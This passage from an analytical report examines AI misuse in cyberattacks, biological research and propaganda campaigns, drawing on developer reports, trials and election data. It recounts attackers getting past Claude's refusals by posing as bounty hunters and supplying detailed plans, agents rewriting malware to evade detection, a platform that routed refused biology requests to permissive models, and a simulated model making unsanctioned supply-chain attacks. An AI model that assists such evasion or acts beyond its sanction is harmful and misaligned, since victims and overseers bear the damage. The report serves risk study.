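Malware loses much of its value once security products recognise it, and the attacker then has to build something new. The group GTG-20006 had AI agents do this. The agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic thinks capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around new detections faster than defenders produce them. Humans still chose each target and adjusted the agents' instructions, but some routine theft, such as copying files from victims' cloud storage, ran on a schedule with nobody involved.

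AI had more freedom in attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to leak it unless they pay. An operator would set a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password could open, and leave an AI agent to examine the system and work until it finished. Operators often did not understand the victims' systems themselves. One of these suspected affiliates broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also copied more than 2,100 access tokens, which let the holder into an account without a password, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work. In another case, the intruders went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

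Anthropic found that even in the most autonomous operations, people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. This partly supports premise 3, that human guidance lets misuse succeed with less capable AI. But the people in these operations had fewer errors to correct, because agents rewrote failed malware and retried searches that had found nothing.

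More autonomy didn't necessarily mean more harm, though. In several of the most serious break-ins in the September report, a human directed every step. Autonomy means each attack takes less human work, and it lets one person run many at the same time.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

It is hard to tell how much AI added to attacks by state hackers and established criminals, because they were already skilled. The person who attacked the Mexican government seems to have had few skills. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered the attack when it found the hacker's conversations with Claude openly available online. Gambit says he broke into federal and state agencies from December 2025 and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the number of records is not the number of victims. Live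 Science reports that a small group carried out the attack, that it breached nine agencies, and that the campaign ended in mid-February 2026.

The hacker claimed to be looking for security flaws in return for a reward, which many organisations offer. Claude became suspicious when he asked it to delete records of its actions, and replied that honest testers document what they do rather than hide it. He then stopped arguing and gave it a detailed plan to follow, which got past its refusals. Claude went on to run thousands of commands on government networks, though it still turned down some requests.

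Thomson Reuters quotes one of his instructions, "Make a Python or something like that…", as a sign of how little he knew about programming. He still got a working tool that looked up taxpayers' details, and then a program that produced false tax certificates containing real data. He couldn't forge the digital seal, so anyone who properly checked a certificate could have discovered the fraud.

Anthropic confirmed that it had investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. OpenAI also banned accounts the attacker had used. The most detailed outside check is *AI in the Breach* by Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems. It examined more than 350 files from the attack, mostly malicious programs that AI had written.

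Parts of the story remain in dispute. OpenAI said its models had refused the attacker's requests, but Dragos found the models had processed the data he collected and turned it into structured reports in Spanish. Claims Journal reported that Mexico's electoral institute had found no breach and that the state of Jalisco denied one. Gambit also had something to gain from publicity, since it published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

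Dragos concentrated on the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. In January 2026 the hacker got into the utility's office network and told Claude to gather information. Claude found a server linking that network to the systems that monitor and control the utility's equipment. The hacker had not been looking for one and showed no real knowledge of industrial systems, but Claude identified the server as important, read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of passwords. None of them worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the hacker ever reached the control systems.

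Dragos saw no new techniques in any of this. The programs relied on methods that anyone can look up, and AI helped by developing tools in hours that would normally take days or weeks. That saves time for an expert, and it may make an attack possible for someone who could neither have written the programs nor hired a person who could.

### How capable the models are

Records of attacks show what people have done with AI, which may be less than the models can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, tests the models' abilities directly. Its simulation "The Last Ones" resembles a real intrusion into a company network, requiring the attacker to complete 32 steps across several machines.

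In 2026 AISI gave the simulation to a version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public. The model completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10, but ten attempts each are too few to say which model is better. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It succeeded 73 per cent of the time on separate expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025.

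Small differences in reliability at each step make a large difference to the chance of completing a long attack. Suppose that the 32 steps are independent and equally difficult. A model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time will finish the attack only about 3 times in 100, because 0.9³² is roughly 0.03. To finish 60 times in 100, it needs a success rate of about 98.4 per cent at each step. In practice the steps are not independent, and an agent can often retry a failed step. But the calculation helps explain how a seemingly modest improvement can take models from almost never completing such an attack to completing it more often than not.

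The simulated networks are small, and the model starts with access to them, so the tests don't cover breaking in. No defenders watch for intruders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI acknowledges that well-defended networks have protections its simulations lack. The results therefore suggest that these models can attack a weak, unwatched network by themselves, but they provide much less evidence about well-defended networks, such as a bank's.

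AISI also estimates how fast these abilities are growing. It measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this task length doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the newer rate would make the tasks almost six times as long, compared with nearly three times at the older rate.

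Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI did not know whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tests were becoming too easy for the models. Attackers may soon get similar abilities from open-weight models, which they can use without a developer's permission. In 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in AISI's tests, and by 2026 the gap had narrowed. That comparison stops at February 2026, so it doesn't show how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview.

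On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. Because the model was not asked to make these attacks, the finding is evidence about autonomous failure rather than misuse.

### Whether any of this was serious harm

None of the attacks described above has been shown to cross the threshold for serious harm. The published accounts report no deaths or injuries. The attacks that came closest to causing physical damage were the failed attempt at the Monterrey utility and an intrusion at an energy company, where affiliates of ShinyHunters claimed they could control electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports no damage from the chargers. Disruption and destruction made up only 2.8 per cent of the actions that Guru and colleagues recorded across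 the 832 banned accounts.

Stolen data can still get people hurt later. A French-speaking activist used Claude to build a site where users could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. He filled it with tens of millions of records, including national health identifiers. Somebody could use the site to find and attack a person. Russia could also use stolen drone designs to kill Ukrainian soldiers. Such deaths would count as harm from misuse, but they would be very hard to trace to the theft, let alone to the AI system that helped with it.

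Financial losses are harder to judge, because these accounts mostly give the number of records stolen, not the money lost. One Russian-speaking criminal wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of data from a single victim. Even if he received the full $2.5 million, that would be one four-hundredth of the $1 billion threshold. The Mexican theft might have cost more. Losses would reach $1 billion if they averaged about $5.13 for each of the 195 million taxpayer records. But Gambit could not say what the hacker had done with the stolen identities, if anything, so there is no good basis for estimating the loss per record.

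Total losses from cybercrime in 2026 would not measure how much AI adds to cyberattacks either. Victims often can't tell whether a thief used AI, and a thief who did use it might have succeeded without it. In 2017, before hackers had AI agents, malware called NotPetya spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. Several Western governments blamed the Russian military. If hackers use AI in the next attack of that size, we will still need to ask what they could have done without it.

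The ShinyHunters cases show how hard it is to tell what AI adds to an attack. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords that programmers had left in the code. The search didn't require AI, because the affiliate used an ordinary scanning tool. Anthropic says that the attacks in its September report were familiar ones, and that AI reduced the skill and labour they required but left the potential payoff largely unchanged. It measures uplift, the advantage AI gives an attacker, by an operation's speed, scale and depth, which describe the attacker's work more directly than the victim's losses. A three-hour takeover of a cloud system is fast, but we don't know how long the same hackers would have taken without Claude.

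If Anthropic is right about costs and payoffs, AI mainly increases the number of people who can carry out an attack and the number of attempts they make. There would be many more attacks of the usual size, and a threshold that applies to single incidents would miss most of that harm. Cyberattacks therefore support the harm claim better if we count total damage than if we count only disasters.

This evidence relies heavily on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel cases it has found, not typical misuse. The company can see only what people do with Claude, and outsiders cannot inspect the full conversations to check how much of the work AI did. Anthropic also sells Claude for defence, and it used its report on GTG-1002 to recommend that security teams adopt AI. Some details have outside support. Microsoft published its own account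 of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July 2026, and Dragos examined files from the Mexican breach.

The published cases could equally understate the danger. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Mythos or Fable, its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards. The attackers it caught were using less capable models, so the lack of a provable billion-dollar loss is poor evidence about what similar people could do with a model that has no safeguards and can complete AISI's 32-step attack.

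## What AI adds to the risk of biological and chemical weapons

Hackers' use of AI is well documented, but there is almost no record of AI being used for biological or chemical weapons, the weapons people most often have in mind when they call the misuse of AI catastrophic. Nobody has documented an AI-enabled attack that caused mass casualties. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper said there had been no major biological or chemical incident so far. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (December 2026) likewise found that terrorists' known uses of AI had not reached that scale.

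People fear how far the harm from these weapons could spread. Chemical weapons poison the people they reach, often within seconds or minutes. Biological weapons cause disease, which may take days or weeks to appear. As Fakti's *The New Danger* notes, some of these diseases pass from person to person, which makes the consequences hard to predict. By the time doctors recognise an outbreak, travellers may have carried the disease abroad. Only contagious agents can spread this way. A nerve agent or a toxin could easily cause serious harm, but to kill millions an attacker would have to make and spread an enormous amount of it.

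Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service MI5, warned in October 2026 that AI could make existing biological weapons more dangerous or help people create new ones, according to Último Segundo's *Quando doenças são transformadas em armas biológicas* (2026). Governments have raised similar alarms before. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* recalls that after 9/11 the Bush administration was so preoccupied with terrorists getting such weapons that the United States went to war in Iraq, while actual terrorists experimented only with crude weapons that killed few people. The article nevertheless argues that the danger is now real, because AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens and because this time the warnings come from AI industry leaders, not politicians. The second reason is weak, since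 industry leaders also benefit when people believe their products are powerful. The strength of the first depends on which parts of the work AI can do.

### Which steps AI could make easier

A biological weapon consists of an agent and a means of spreading it. To make one, an attacker has to know what to do and how to work out what went wrong when it fails. He also needs a laboratory, equipment and materials, and hands-on skills, such as keeping a sample free of contamination. Researchers call these skills tacit knowledge, and people learn them by watching and practising.

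AI helps most directly with information. It can find and explain research, plan experiments and suggest why one failed. It helps less with materials, which someone still has to sell and deliver. How much it helps with hands-on skill is disputed. A chatbot can't do the lab work, but it can explain what seems to be wrong in a photograph of an experiment, which may replace some of the practice a person would otherwise need.

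*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that step-by-step guidance from AI could let a group like Aum Shinrikyo do far more damage than the cult did. It cites as evidence that some AI systems without bioweapons safeguards already score above experts on many virology tests. Those tests measure information, but Aum's failures had several causes besides a lack of information.

The relevant systems include not only chatbots but also specialised models that researchers use to design biological molecules. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models to help design complete genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses that infect bacteria. Scientists still had to build and test the designs. Tools like these matter more for new weapons than for known ones, because a known agent doesn't need designing.

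### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on hands-on work. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main laboratory techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They all received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

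The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models' safety classifiers, which would normally block dangerous requests, were off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them.

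The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. They calculated that, at the success rate they actually saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The null result is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, though it counts against a very large effect.

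Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task in a sequence would overstate the effect, because the same analysis gave a ratio of only 1.32 for the three core tasks. An unplanned analysis deserves less trust than a planned one, but this one makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 made a novice five or ten times as likely to succeed at a typical task.

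The group with AI did get further before failing. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and it grew human cells about six days sooner. Both groups still rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

One reason the models didn't help more is that they were often wrong. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, two research organisations, SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations, found frequent incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge (skill that comes from practice) was not the only barrier. The trial is a poor guide to later models because a better chatbot can give fewer wrong answers, even if it does little to supply practical skill.

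Developers have since replaced the models used in the trial. Participants started with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in August, when much of the trial was over. No comparable trial of 2026 models is known. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. But they could not study outside the sessions, and they had to stop after eight weeks, while a determined attacker could go on for years.

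Experts had expected a much larger effect. Before the results were known, specialists and forecasters with strong records predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were too high. This is a reason to be cautious about expert guesses of how much AI would help an attacker, at least where nobody has tested the effect in a laboratory.

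### What the developers' thresholds mean

AI developers have drawn more alarming conclusions than the trial seems to support. Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, and another, CB-2, for novel weapons. In 2026 it judged that its models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. As a precaution, OpenAI has rated its leading models "High" for biological and chemical risk since July 2025, when Hong and colleagues' trial, in which most participants failed, was still under way.

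The two are compatible because this kind of threshold determines when a developer adds safeguards, which it may do before it has proof of danger. Anthropic says its tests of 2025 models clearly showed that those models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The evidence for current models is no longer certain, so the company restricts a wide range of biological questions on its strongest ones. The ratings show that developers can no longer rule out substantial uplift, but not how large the uplift is.

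AI developers have mixed incentives. Restrictions annoy paying scientists, which gives developers a reason not to impose them lightly. But warning that a model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is. Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* includes the accusation that AI companies spread panic to show off how powerful their models are.

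In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, even though the model stayed below CB-2. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts might gain more than beginners because they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. If so, present models may help a state laboratory more than the untrained loner Amodei worries about. That would not make them safe, because a successful attack that takes many difficult steps is more likely to come from a skilled team.

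### Weapons work or ordinary science

Anthropic's September 2026 report also includes five biological cases. In May 2026 its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The applicants looked like civilians, but the work was to be done at a military research institute. Anthropic found that the request would normally have gone through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

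Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. He then had Claude write much of the code that routed biological questions to more permissive models, telling it that the aim was to reduce excessive refusals.

Another researcher used Claude for several weeks to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The conversations all took place on Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked such work. The company estimates that Claude's help was limited and mostly clerical. In a third case, a reseller's customer used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The draft, including the hypothesis and experimental design, took about an hour. The classifier allowed the work because the application proposed weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone make one more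 dangerous.

The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes. One researcher told Claude to keep his progress reports vague about what he was working on. The classifier allowed most of this work by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were experts studying new compounds.

Misuse, as defined here, requires that somebody wanted or accepted harm, and none of the five cases has been shown to meet that definition. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. It presents the cases as evidence that scientists linked to certain states evade its controls to do research with military uses, not that an attack is imminent. In 30 days of activity connected with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

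Even honest scientists may not know what their research is for. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. The content of a request often doesn't show its purpose either. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind researcher's point that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also be used to make a weapon. Developers therefore have to look at who is asking, which is difficult when people use false accounts.

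Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries because it thinks naming them could put the scientists at risk. That is a fair reason, but it means outsiders can't check whether the military connections are as suspicious as the company thinks.

### Who would attack, and how anyone would know

The best-documented use of AI by terrorists is for conventional violence. A researcher interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, and Homeland Security Newswire reports that they had used leading AI models to make bombs deadlier, plan tactics and learn from failed attacks. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional attacks about the same priority as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be cumulative rather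 than revolutionary. A group that already kills people with bombs has little reason to spend months in a laboratory, unless it wants to kill far more people than bombs can.

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Harvard's Belfer Center, 2026), Casper, Kamachee and colleagues assume that such an attack might happen and ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to it. They end with nine falsifiable predictions about a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack. Their threshold for a major attack is almost the same as this report's threshold for serious harm.

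Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the attacker would probably use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. He sees credible risks within months or a year or two, "if not now", and expects that something will happen eventually. He is more confident about cyberattacks than about biology and chemistry, where researchers publish less and nobody knows what a model could do if someone drew out its full abilities. His timing is a judgement about trends, and he doesn't give a probability for a biological attack.

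Casper's prediction about the type of model would be hard to check after some attacks. The developer of a closed model may have records of the attacker's conversations, but an open-weight model can run on the attacker's own computer, so investigators would have to find that computer. They might not know whom to look for. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American expert group, considers the authorities not fully ready to determine who was responsible for the next biological attack. If the attacker used a disease that also circulates naturally, people might mistake the attack for an ordinary outbreak.

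Even a complete record of an attacker's conversations with an AI would not show how much the AI had added, because the attacker might have succeeded without it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, five of the nine novices who completed the core tasks worked without AI.

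## What AI adds to propaganda

AI-written propaganda is much easier to study than AI-assisted biological weapons, because people produce a great deal of it and researchers can test its effects on volunteers. To change what a population does, an influence operation must produce content, then get people to see it, believe it and act on it, for instance by voting differently or staying at home.

In an example with invented numbers, an operation publishes 10,000 articles and each has five real readers. One reader in 50 comes to believe something new, and one in ten of those people votes differently, so the operation changes 100 votes. If AI lets the same staff publish 100,000 articles, they will change 1,000 votes, but only if each extra article also finds five readers. If the same readers just have more articles to choose from, the total stays at 100.

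### Producing content

AI has made the first step very easy. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations as well as the hackers and biologists described earlier. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran one of them, publishing at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites under the names of invented journalists. The agency seems to have worked for whoever paid, and it sometimes had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

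In Bangladesh, one person wrote a program that had Claude invent news in batches of 15 headlines and three full stories. The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. They were meant for livestreams to rural viewers with limited literacy, and the person wrote that "no one knows the news is fake."

Propagandists also use AI for office work. A Russian operative in the Central African Republic had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. He also used it to score his staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss.

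The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) quotes Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower and former data engineer, as saying that anyone can now cheaply run an operation of a quality that was impossible in 2016. She adds that people can evade content moderation by changing each post slightly until some get through. Cheap content therefore also helps a little with the second step.

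### Getting people to see it

Anthropic and OpenAI rate the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category 1, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category 6. The table lists ten operations the companies disrupted. The last Iranian case and the Latin American one come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, and Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* gives the ratings for both.

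| Operation | Main means of distribution | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Fake accounts on one platform | 1 |
| LKM Company | Fake news sites and X accounts | 2 |
| Election platform for Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts | 2 |
| Iranian opposition in exile | Its own media and fake personas | 2 |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Videos on several social networks | 3 |
| Iranian state propaganda | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards | 3 |
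| Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 fake influencer accounts | 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | An FM radio station and local news outlets | 4 |
| Iranian fake journalists | About a dozen real news outlets | 4 |
| Russian operation in Latin America | A fake think-tank and traditional media | 5 |

The three highest-rated operations all got their material into media that already had an audience. So did the ninth case, which Anthropic did not rate. Staff and contractors of Russian state media used Claude as a sub-editor, and some of Claude's text went out on air. By contrast, most of the content in Anthropic's cases drew little or no genuine engagement.

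AI helped the Iranian fake journalists get published. They used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors, and nearly 100 articles appeared under seven invented names. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, as saying the copy read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to print it. A fluent human writer could have done the same, though at greater cost.

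The Latin American operation depended more on people. Its Russian operators set up a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, and hired locals to interview experts and write reports, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, much of the centre's published work seems to have been the employees' own research. The operators used AI mainly to write internal reports.

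OpenAI put this operation in Category 5, the first it had placed so high, because the operation had probably prompted public comments by politicians in several countries. But CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI could not confirm everything the operators claimed. The operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. The Malaysian platform let users choose how many artificial views a politician's posts would get, and someone requested a million for the prime minister. People who sell influence have good reason to exaggerate it, so their figures are poor evidence of reach.

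The low ratings are not conclusive either, because Anthropic can see an operation while someone is preparing it but not after the content leaves Claude. It banned several operators before they had time to build an audience, so their failure doesn't show how many people they would have reached.

### Being believed

The best evidence on the third step comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated the policy again. Nobody told them whether they were chatting with an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

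Compared with the control group, the AI models moved people by roughly 13 points, while ordinary people recruited online moved their partners by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9 and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, reached 8.3, even though they had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters rose to 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance, and still trailed the AI by about four.

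The AI won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, people who read more claims changed their minds more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were barely more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. This would help a propagandist, since inventing claims takes less work than finding true ones.

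These results extend two large experiments from 2025. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science*, identified supplying information as the most effective strategy, and the team told the AI to use it in the 2026 experiments. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, showed that a chatbot can shift voters' preferences. The 2026 experiments add a comparison with skilled humans, which matters for uplift because a propagandist without AI could hire skilled persuaders.

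The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from changing one's vote, but the result shows that the AI could affect more than survey answers.

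Most of the effect faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A conversation in the last week before an election would therefore matter far more than one held months earlier.

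### From a paid conversation to a feed

The 13-point effect is weak evidence of what an AI-written post would do in a social media feed. The participants had agreed to take part, received about £12 an hour and typically chatted for 14 minutes, whereas most propaganda reaches people who didn't agree to see it and are scrolling past. The AI's advantage came from volume. Six replies of 294 words add up to nearly 1,800 words, many times the length of an ordinary post, and someone who looks at a post for two seconds doesn't have time to read 37 claims.

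One-way political messages have small effects even when professionals make them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, which found in 59 randomised experiments that political advertising had small effects regardless of context, message, sender or receiver. For mass persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues think how many people see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is.

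A chatbot conversation that someone chooses to start is much closer to the experiments. But *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Most of those who ask about politics want facts, such as the date of the election, rather than advice on whom to vote for. Whoever controls the chatbot would be best placed to exploit these conversations, because an outside propagandist can't easily change its answers.

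### What happened in elections

AI-generated advertising hardly featured in the American presidential election of 2024, which people had expected to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found only about $50,000 of spending on such ads in that cycle. For the midterm elections of November 2026, it found more than $187 million, spent on close to 300 ads.

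Over 90 per cent of that money supported Republicans, but the Democrats won a landslide. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, hiding with his allies in a Trojan horse. Another showed James Talarico, a Democrat in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both men won. Strategists quoted in KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) did not think the ads had been decisive, partly because many were absurd. One strategist expected AI ads to be indistinguishable from real footage by 2028.

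A lost election is weak evidence that an ad did nothing, because the candidate might have lost by more without it. Polls had predicted the landslide, but the people who answered them had already seen months of advertising. In Texas, Ken Paxton's supporters ran an AI-generated ad showing his primary rival, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat. Paxton won the primary and then lost to Talarico, but these results, like the one in Michigan, are weak evidence of an ad's effect. A good test would show the ads in some randomly chosen districts and not in others.

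Most of these ads were also open campaigning, so they are limited evidence about covert operations. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that Russia, Iran and others tried to influence the midterms, with little apparent effect. Three groups of accounts linked to China drew most of their attention from their own circles. A long-running Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, put more than 150,000 posts on X, but it was also targeting Israel and the coming French elections. Investigators saw no surge of foreign activity around election day and no sign that anyone had altered the count. Open Measures' *After the Vote* found that the results raised tensions within political communities without setting off disruptive activity.

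Some operations may still be undiscovered. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that people targeted by a foreign government have a reason to keep quiet about it. He also thinks such campaigns try to change perceptions over years, which would make one election the wrong test. That may be true, but it makes their effectiveness harder to disprove, since any single failure would be consistent with long-term success.

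### Whether supply was ever the limit

Sceptics argue that AI supplies more content, which propaganda never lacked. People have limited attention and firm opinions, and already have far more to read than they can get through. The LKM network's thousands of little-read articles support this view, as do the Russian operations that did better because they had a radio station or unwitting staff. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations are likely to fail to reach an audience unless an influencer or politician shares their material. Some operators do target influencers. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who was already criticising the United States.

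The best reply to the sceptics is that AI could automate personal conversation. Articles were always cheap to copy, but conversations took up people's time, and there were never enough canvassers to talk to everyone. Suppose a candidate trails by 10,000 votes. He needs just over 5,000 of his opponent's voters to switch, because each switch narrows the gap by two. If one conversation in 50 changes a vote (an invented rate), he needs about 250,000 conversations. At 14 minutes each, they would take roughly 58,000 hours and cost more than £8 million at the £140 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers. AI could hold the same conversations for a small fraction of that.

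The calculation assumes that 250,000 of the opponent's voters are willing to chat for 14 minutes, and AI does nothing to make them willing. Hackenburg and colleagues list the difficulty of getting people to chat among the barriers to mass persuasion, along with identity checks that keep automated accounts off messaging platforms. Trained persuaders were scarce, so the reply refutes the claim that supply never mattered, but it doesn't show that demand no longer matters.

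An operator can get round people's reluctance to talk to strangers by posing as someone they know. Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group in exile. The operators cloned a real activist's Telegram account and had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't realise that AI was involved. The operators also built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran and sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

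This comes closer to the conditions of the persuasion experiments than any fake news site does, and it adds a relationship their participants did not have. But the operation reached only Category 2, and nobody has measured whether it changed anyone's mind. It also relied on a particular man's reputation, which an operator can't reproduce for a million voters.

### Swarms of AI personas

Some researchers worry about swarms, in which one operator runs thousands of AI personas that remember past conversations, respond to real people and adjust their messages based on what works. Older bots mostly repeat the same messages, which makes them easier to detect. A swarm could join a community, behave like its members for months and then make a fringe opinion look popular. This could change members' minds even if no persona won an argument, because people take cues from what those around them seem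 to believe.

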